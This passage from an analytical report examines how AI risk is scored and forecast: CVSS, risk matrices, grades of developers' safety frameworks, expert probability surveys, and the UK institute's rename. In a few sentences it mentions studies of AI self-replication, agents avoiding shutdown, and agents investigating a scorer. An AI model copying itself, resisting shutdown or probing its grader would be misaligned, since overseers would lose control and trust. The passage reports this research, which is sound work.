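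The assessor rounds the sum up to one decimal place, and the score is zero if there is no impact. C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality (whether the attacker can read data), integrity (whether they can alter it) and availability (whether they can make the system unusable). AV stands for the route of attack, AC for its complexity, PR for the privileges an attacker needs beforehand, and UI for whether a user has to do something, such as click on a link.

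Suppose a weakness lets anyone on the internet read all the data on a server without a password or a user's help, but not alter or block anything. C is then 0.56, while I and A are 0, which gives an impact of 3.60. If the assessor judges the attack's complexity to be low, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, a High score.

If the assessor judges the complexity to be high, 0.77 becomes 0.44 and exploitability drops to 2.22. The total is 5.82, which rounds up to 5.9, a Medium score. Because of that one judgment, a company that promises to fix High weaknesses within a week could leave this one for months.

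Competent people can also disagree about complexity. Under the specification, complexity is high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, so that the attacker has to put measurable effort into preparation or execution. An AI model that makes that preparation easy might change the rating from "high" to "low", which would raise the score even though the software hadn't changed.

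Scores can vary even when the same person rates the same weakness twice. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and later asked 59 of them to rate the same weaknesses again. Of those 59 people, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time.

Critics also say that the formula itself lacks a justification, and other organisations have built rival systems. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to the same 600 weaknesses that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024.

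| System | What it rates | Result | Weaknesses in its top three occupied bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity | 0 to 10 | More than half |
| Exploitability Index | Likelihood of exploitation, judged from the written description and the product's history | 0 to 10 | More than half |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | Probability that attackers will exploit the weakness within 30 days | 0 to 1 | Four |
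| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | What an organisation should do | One of four labels, from "Track" to "Act" | Depends on the organisation's mission |

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.01 to 0.03 between pairs of systems. Only five weaknesses appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

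Some of this disagreement is expected because the systems measure different things. A severe weakness can still be unlikely to attract attackers. The method also exaggerates the disagreement. Before calculating kappa for the numerical systems, the researchers sorted each system's scores into ten bands of equal width. Most EPSS probabilities are very low and most CVSS scores are not, so a weakness's two scores would rarely fall in the same band even if both systems ranked the weaknesses identically. Comparisons by rank avoid this problem, and they showed that CVSS had a weak to moderate correlation with both EPSS and the Exploitability Index.

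Koscinski and colleagues also judge EPSS rather harshly. Of the weaknesses that a US government catalogue lists as exploited, fewer than 20% had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before being listed, which they take as a failure of prediction. But if a forecaster gives 100 weaknesses a 10% chance each and attackers exploit ten of them, the forecast was exactly right, even though none of the ten scored above 50%. A fairer test would take every weakness that scored about 10% and check whether attackers went on to exploit about 10% of them.

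A security team that starts with the top CVSS bands has several hundred urgent cases, while a team that uses EPSS has four, even though both have done their arithmetic correctly.

These systems were designed for ordinary software, and an early test suggested that they fit AI models badly. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs* (2024), Bahar and Wazan collected 56 published attacks on language models and had three language models score them with CVSS and other systems. The scores hardly varied from one attack to another. This makes sense for CVSS, because most attacks on a chatbot arrive over the internet and need no special privileges, so several of the eight questions nearly always get the same answer. However, some of the similarity may have come from the models that did the scoring. The test also predates the agents of 2026,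 whose weaknesses can expose any system the agent can access.

### Likelihood-and-impact grids

Many national governments compare threats as different as floods and terrorism on a grid of likelihood against impact. The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register has five bands for each. The likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%, and the impact bands for deaths run from 1–8 to more than 1,000. Officials choose a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each threat and place it on the grid.

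Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique of such grids, shows mathematically that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two very different risks can fall in the same box, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

He also found that grids can do worse than a random guess when likelihood and severity move in opposite directions. A simple grid might divide each into "low" and "high" at 50%. One risk has a likelihood of 60% and would cause 15% of the worst possible damage, which gives an expected loss of 9%. Another has a likelihood of 40% and would cause 35% of the worst damage, which gives an expected loss of 14%. The first is rated medium because its likelihood is high and its severity is low. The second is rated low because both are low, even though it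 is the larger risk. The same reversal happens for every pair of risks in these two categories when each risk's likelihood and severity add up to 75%. For those pairs, the grid is always wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. This pattern is plausible because larger disasters do tend to be rarer.

The UK grid is better designed than this. Each step up in likelihood or deaths is roughly a fivefold increase, so going up one step in deaths and down one in likelihood leaves the expected number of deaths about the same. The design fails in the top band for deaths, which has no upper limit. A 6% chance of 1,100 deaths and a 24% chance of a million deaths share a box, although the first implies 66 expected deaths and the second 240,000. A 4% chance of a million deaths would go in a lower box than the 6% chance of 1,100. Nearly all the severe harms that developers' frameworks describe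 would fall in that top band.

The register left AI off the grid because it treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a continuing challenge that gradually weakens the economy or national security, and the grid did not include chronic risks. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to riskification than to securitization. The register did rate cyber attacks on infrastructure and large biological attacks, but it gave no separate figure for how much AI adds to either. It also judged the likelihood of malicious threats over two years and of other threats over five, so a reader can't directly compare the rating for an attack with the one for an accident.

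Ratings like these can lose their meaning when someone reuses them elsewhere. For example, an Australian campaigner might cite the UK's rating for a biological attack to argue that Australia needs an AI law. The rating shows that another government takes such attacks seriously, but it isn't an independent estimate of the danger AI poses to Australians. British officials chose the scenario with British cities and hospitals in mind, and the rating covers all biological attacks, whether or not the attackers use AI.

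Researchers have proposed risk grids designed for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Wisakanto and others, with ten levels of risk and severity bands that range from marginal to globally catastrophic. This range addresses the problem of an open-ended top band, but the bands are deliberately broad. If the likelihood and severity bands each cover a factor of ten, two risks in the same box can differ by up to a factor of 100.

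Grids can reasonably be defended because their users often need only a rough answer. An official deciding whether to stockpile a vaccine can make do with "unlikely but catastrophic", and a precise figure could suggest knowledge that nobody has. Problems arise when people treat the boxes as measurements, for example by ranking dozens of threats and dividing a budget according to the ranking.

### Grades for safety frameworks

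SaferAI has also scored the developers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and since revised. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four areas: risk identification (how a company finds risks), risk analysis (how it sets its risk tolerance and thresholds), risk treatment (its safeguards), and governance (who decides and who checks).

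A company could receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. One researcher gave the initial marks, and two others reviewed them all for consistency. The researchers then averaged the marks using weights based on their own view of what matters, with each area counting for 25% of the total.

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
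| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere (lowest overall) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best mark on each criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row is the most useful for judging what is feasible. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from banks and nuclear operators. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

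Companies also scored close to zero on public consultation. This criterion measures whether a company consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators, when it decides how much risk to accept. Eleven companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for saying that it draws on research and on information from industry forums.

These marks barely affect the totals. Public consultation makes up half of a criterion group that counts for 20% of the section on risk tolerance, which counts for 35% of one of four equally weighted areas. Full marks for consultation would therefore add only 0.875 points out of 100 (50% × 20% × 35% × 25%), while protection against model theft is worth more than four points. People who think the main problem is that companies choose the acceptable risk on everyone else's behalf would give consultation much more weight. That would lower every company's total but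 hardly change the ranking.

Other weights change the ranking. If governance counted for 15% of the total and the other areas shared the rest equally, OpenAI would score 33% and Anthropic 32%. The order of the top two therefore means very little, but no plausible set of weights would put Cohere ahead of either.

Other graders have reached different results. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only the text of the frameworks, while others also considered safety research and reports on individual models. Meta's framework is more explicit about how it models threats, and Google DeepMind's contains more phrases like "if deemed necessary".

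The main limitation is the focus on text. A company can score well for promises it doesn't keep, or badly because it hasn't promised things it already does. The study mentions that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The scores also reward having a process regardless of its quality, so a company that sets its capability thresholds far too high still gets credit for having them.

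SaferAI is not entirely independent, either. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The criteria follow earlier work whose first author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the assessment. Some of them reward SaferAI's own approach, such as the one that asks for a risk tolerance expressed as a probability multiplied by a severity, on which every company scored zero. A company could choose and state such a tolerance today, but showing that its models stay within it would require estimates like those in the cyber study, and SaferAI advises against basing decisions on those estimates.

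The grades are most convincing as a record of changes over time, because applying the same criteria to two versions of a document shows what has been lost. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it replaced a threshold for AI research that mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress with one about "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. The grades fell in both cases, and the study quotes the wording so readers can judge for themselves. Anthropic's grades apply to its May 2025 policy, before a rewrite removed its promise to pause regardless of competitors.

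### The nuclear precedent

Defenders of numerical scores often point to nuclear power, where the first attempt at estimating risk numerically was also poor. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). A team under MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen listed the sequences of failures that could lead to a serious accident and multiplied the probabilities of the steps in each sequence. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

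Physicists who reviewed a draft of the Reactor Safety Study for the American Physical Society found that it had badly underestimated the cancers that would follow a nuclear accident, and the final report gave higher figures. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the report's margins of error were "greatly understated" and that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The group also found the report's summary misleading, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

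Lewis's group nevertheless recommended that the commission use the method more. Two months after the commission's statement, a stuck valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania let cooling water escape, the operators misread what was happening, and the reactor partly melted down. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. After the accident, its approach gradually became a standard part of nuclear regulation.

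The critics could find these errors because the numbers were explicit. The physicists could not have recalculated a meltdown risk described only as "very low." Murray and colleagues make the same argument about AI in their paper on method. They say reviewers can see that something is wrong if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the annual figures don't change, but nobody can refute a prediction of "significant" harm.

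Rasmussen's team estimated an average of one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had operated for more than 14,000 years in total, so that rate would imply fewer than one melt. There had been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This is good evidence that the central estimate was too optimistic for reactors in general, though it doesn't cleanly refute the estimate, because the team studied only two American designs.

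That test took 36 years, and AI models change within months. Nuclear engineers also had records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas attackers don't publish their failures and adapt when defences improve. A year without a rise in losses would not clearly refute SaferAI's cyber model, because the model assumes that safeguards don't work and that defenders don't respond.

WASH-1400's summary compared the danger from reactors with that from falling meteorites, and supporters of nuclear power repeated the comparison before reviewers had finished checking the calculations behind it. SaferAI has been more careful and explicitly advises against using its figures for decisions.

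Explicit numbers help researchers find where estimates differ. In the comparison of human and simulated experts, the two groups nearly agreed on the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds but disagreed widely on the quantities, such as how many criminals would try and how much each success would cost. Police and insurers hold some records of these quantities, so researchers could start there to narrow the tenfold gap.

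## What do experts' probabilities of catastrophe establish?

Police and insurers can supply some of the numbers for a cyber risk model, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. Researchers who want to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe therefore ask experts for their judgment. The answers are good evidence of what those experts believe, but much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

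### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from biased decisions to weapons. On average, the experts gave each risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030, even if governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. If governments and companies carry on as they are, the average estimate is at least 10% for 18 of the risks.

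"Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy or privacy. Earlier forecasting tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, and their estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

The researchers recruited participants through a database of authors and conference attendees, nominations by colleagues, a public sign-up form and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited through the database and nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America.

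This was a Delphi study, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They then saw the group's answers and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own. 214 participants (79%) finished all three rounds.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With practical mitigations | Experts in that field |
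|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 71 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the top few risks means little. Five risks stay above 10% with mitigations. Three of them are not security threats in the usual sense: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralization.

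### What the headline hides

The definition of catastrophe covers very different events. A million deaths and $100 billion in losses are equivalent only if one death counts the same as $100,000 of damage. One participant doubted that practical measures could keep the harm from biased AI decisions under $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years. If the participant was using the five-year total, small losses across many loan and job applications would count as a catastrophe.

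The percentages are also averages, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on the worst outcomes. In an invented example, if nine experts say 0.5% and a tenth says 50%, their average is 5.45%. This risk would join the list of those above 5%, although nine of the ten experts put it well below that. Bates makes a similar complaint in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* about averaging estimates that span several orders of magnitude. The confidence intervals show how far the average might move with another sample of similar experts, but not how widely the experts differ or whether they share a mistake.

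The sample probably skews the estimates upward. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists may worry most about their own specialty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Some of the groups were also small, with only 34 people qualified to rate environmental harm.

"All 24" includes a risk to the welfare of AI systems. Participants did not agree on what that question meant, and the researchers left it out of their main charts. Other categories overlap. "Competitive dynamics", for instance, is a race that makes developers careless, so a catastrophe it caused would probably also fall into another category. Because of this overlap, readers can't calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe from the published figures. With mitigations, it would be above 70% if the 24 risks were independent, but could be as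 low as 12% if they all arose together. The researchers didn't ask about this overall chance and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

The paper says that its percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", but much of this caution is missing from the public summary. On the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that 18 of the 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and that most established risk frameworks would call such a probability "intolerable". The paper's two sources for this are guidelines from US agencies that manage dams. Engineers can inspect a dam, whereas the AI probabilities being compared with the limit are averages of experts' opinions.

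### Two groups 250 times apart

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. Neither group changed its forecasts much after four months of discussion.

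FRI then brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that FRI chose them because they disagreed. The "concerned" group was 11 specialists referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. The "sceptical" group was nine superforecasters and two specialists. The gap between the two groups therefore doesn't show how much experts in general disagree.

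Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants at the start, and 0.12% and 20% by the end. Some of this change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

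The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. The groups also gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Dividing each group's final median probability of catastrophe by these figures gives a rough estimate of the risk if such AI arrives, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Nearly all of their disagreement is therefore about what would happen after it arrives.

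The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

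The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closer to demonstrating such abilities than anything available in 2023, but METR's account of agents investigating a scorer does not establish that they can copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

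### Randomness and ignorance

A single probability is hard to interpret partly because it combines two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Which side comes up is random, but the markings on the three hidden sides are fixed, and the person doesn't know them.

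Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gets three different numbers from this die. Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the strength of the evidence for a star, which he calls Belief, is 1/6. Two sides definitely have no star, which leaves four that could, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability of a star is 1/3.

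An expert's view of an AI catastrophe can take the same form, with three parts that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Lohn's other examples use the probabilities from the FRI study.

| Possible view | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
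|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, with full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Concerned, with almost no evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Sceptical, half ignorant | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned, with the sceptic's Belief | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

The first two people both say 25%, but one has strong evidence on each side and the other has almost none. The people in the last two rows see equally little evidence for a catastrophe, yet their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because they disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't claim that this happened in the FRI study. He thinks the two groups' stated reasons point to different levels of Belief, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle whether those levels differed. He recommends that policymakers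 keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

His formula for probability leaves out ignorance, which can make its results misleading when there is a lot of it. In the second row, raising C from 0.001 to 0.003 would double the probability to 50%, although the expert would still know almost nothing. For the die, someone who gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star would say 5/12, not 1/3. Experts who say "25%" probably don't have anything like this formula in mind.

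Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, based on independent evidence. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% under one standard rule and 4.2% under another. A simple average would be 17.5%. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something unknowable. His extra questions are useful even without the formulas, because a government with strong evidence of danger has reason to act on it, while one with almost no evidence has more reason to fund research.

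### The case against using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these probabilities in making policy at all. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to them, and that it can't do so with a number that has no sound basis. Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which would burden many people because of a speculative danger.

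Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident because they have records of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can help scientists estimate the risk of an event that has no past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. They also use physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI has no accepted theory of this kind, because the outcome depends on future technology and on how governments respond.

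That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show skill at predicting very rare events. They imagine two forecasters. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet if the two answered separate sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better, even with a scoring rule fairly sensitive to such errors.

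That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So researchers could in principle detect overestimates of rare events by asking enough questions about such events. The lack of comparable cases is the stronger objection, because a good record on, say, floods and bank failures would not show that a forecaster understands superintelligent AI.

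Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Neither group has much evidence with which to correct its estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. They consider that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

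The Delphi study does better than the surveys they dismiss, because it published its data and the participants' reasons. But most of the argument against those surveys also applies to the study, because published reasons are not a theory or a set of past cases.

### What defenders of the numbers reply

Defenders of these estimates point out that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to state a number. A costly rule is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above some level, as with the extra safeguards for a model that may be dangerous. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is therefore acting as if the chance were below that level. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a claim that compares probabilities without giving numbers. A reader objected in a comment on their essay that if the risk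 is so uncertain, they can't be confident of this either.

The exact probability often matters less than the dispute suggests, because a measure with few downsides can be worthwhile even at a low estimate. One participant in the FRI study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Their objection is strongest for measures with large downsides, such as halting AI development, that are justified only near the top of the range.

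In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends using probabilities for rare and unprecedented events. She was then a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus and had worked on the FRI study. According to an automatic summary of the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of her reasons is accountability, since people can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate. Without them, it would have been much harder to see that the two groups in the FRI study agreed about the arrival of powerful AI but disagreed about its consequences.

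Recent forecasting errors weaken the claim that experts tend to exaggerate, at least about the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that models later achieved.

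### From short-term forecasts to catastrophes

Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores may also have underestimated the danger. Anyone who gave a low probability of catastrophe because they expected slow progress should now raise that probability. This applies to some of the sceptics in the FRI study. As a group, the sceptics gave a median date of 2450 for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

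However, a high benchmark score would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. A system would also have to pursue harmful goals or help someone who does, and people would have to fail to stop it. A forecaster can be wrong about the speed of progress and right about how society responds, or the reverse. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but still disagreed about extinction. Where their short-term forecasts match, the results can't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

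Practice also helps less with forecasting catastrophes, because nobody gets repeated feedback on human extinction. People who forecast benchmark results find out within months whether they were right and can adjust.

The Delphi study falls between these extremes because its forecasts cover only five years and its threshold for catastrophe is much lower than extinction. The panel's averages imply that, if nobody adds precautions, the expected number of the 24 risks that will reach the catastrophic level by September 2030 is at least two. This holds even if the risks are linked, although one event could count under several headings. If none of them reaches that level, that will be some evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, but it won't be conclusive, because linked risks could easily all fail to happen together.

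Scoring the panel would require agreed rules for deciding whether, for example, a "global loss of privacy" has happened, whether AI caused it, and which scenario came true. The researchers deliberately described the practical precautions in a single sentence, so participants may have imagined quite different policies. Independent judges could agree on the rules now, before anyone knows which answer would favour the panel.

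## How far has the security framing changed policy?

Between 2023 and 2026, governments and developers founded and renamed testing institutes, wrote limits on computing power into law, and paused training runs, while experts still disagreed about the probability of a catastrophe. The US defence department also blacklisted a developer. Officials defended most of these steps on security grounds, but they might have taken many of them without the security framing.

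### What would count as an effect

A framing can change what ministers spend time on, which institutions exist and what they study. It can also provide a legal trigger (a condition that sets off a duty) or lead to exceptional powers, such as the power to block a model's release without a hearing. Ministers' attention is weak evidence that the framing has had an effect, because giving it takes almost no effort. Exceptional powers are much better evidence, because securitization theory predicts them and ordinary policy-making rarely produces them.

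AI policy can also change for reasons other than security framing. Events can force a response however people describe them, models keep getting more capable, companies lobby for rules that suit them, and elections replace the people in charge. To credit the framing, a researcher has to show that security language came before a decision and that the decision would have been different without it. If officials decide first and then call the decision a security matter, the framing only justifies it. That justification can still matter a great deal when a law gives extra powers to whoever makes a security claim.

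### Experiments on wording

Experiments can separate the effect of wording from these rival causes because researchers randomly assign what people read. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Present harms concerned participants more than catastrophe throughout.

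This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about governments, because an institute with a fixed staff has to choose what to study even if voters care about both. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than hearing years of speeches. And extinction is only one kind of security threat, one that involves no foreign enemy, so the result may not apply to talk of a race with China.

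Few experiments have tested national-security and arms-race frames. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports one that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Some respondents read a nationalist message that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead in AI, some read that an arms race could lead to war, and some read a message about humanity's common interest. The messages mostly had little effect, although the warning about war lowered support for spending more on military AI. The nationalist message had no clear effect, perhaps because many Americans already agreed with it.

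Policymakers are harder to experiment on. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed thousands of US state legislators about AI policy and found that stories engaged them about as well as expert information did. But opening an email or clicking on a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a law. None of these experiments measured a change in policy, so the rest of the evidence has to come from cases.

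### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised research on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Its founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four likely areas for early tests: misuse, effects on society (including biased outputs and discrimination), the security of AI systems, and loss of control.

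On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

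Ministers also claimed that nothing had been lost, because bias had never mattered much to the institute. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". A spokesperson went further in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), saying that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities". The 2023 document contradicts this by including work on bias in the institute's plans. The institute may have done little of that work, and if so, the government mainly dropped a promise rather than existing work. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

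Critics mainly objected to the UK AI Safety Institute dropping its focus on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to the agency's partnership with the defence laboratory and argued that frontier models could themselves threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyber attacks.

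Kyle answered that his department would handle bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on AI assurance. In July 2026 a new reorganisation broke up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office but did not specify where the work on bias would go.

The AI Security Institute continued most of its other research after it was renamed. *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas, and only cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse are security topics in the narrow sense. The others are autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence, which covers manipulation and persuasion. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute had no evidence of a model trying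 to replicate spontaneously. The report also covers research on how chatbots influence political opinions, which readers would not expect from the institute's new name alone.

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited as a reason for the change a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. That trend would explain more work on weapons and cyber attacks, but not why the government announced that it was dropping work on bias, and still less why it mentioned freedom of speech, which the founding document had not listed as a topic for testing.

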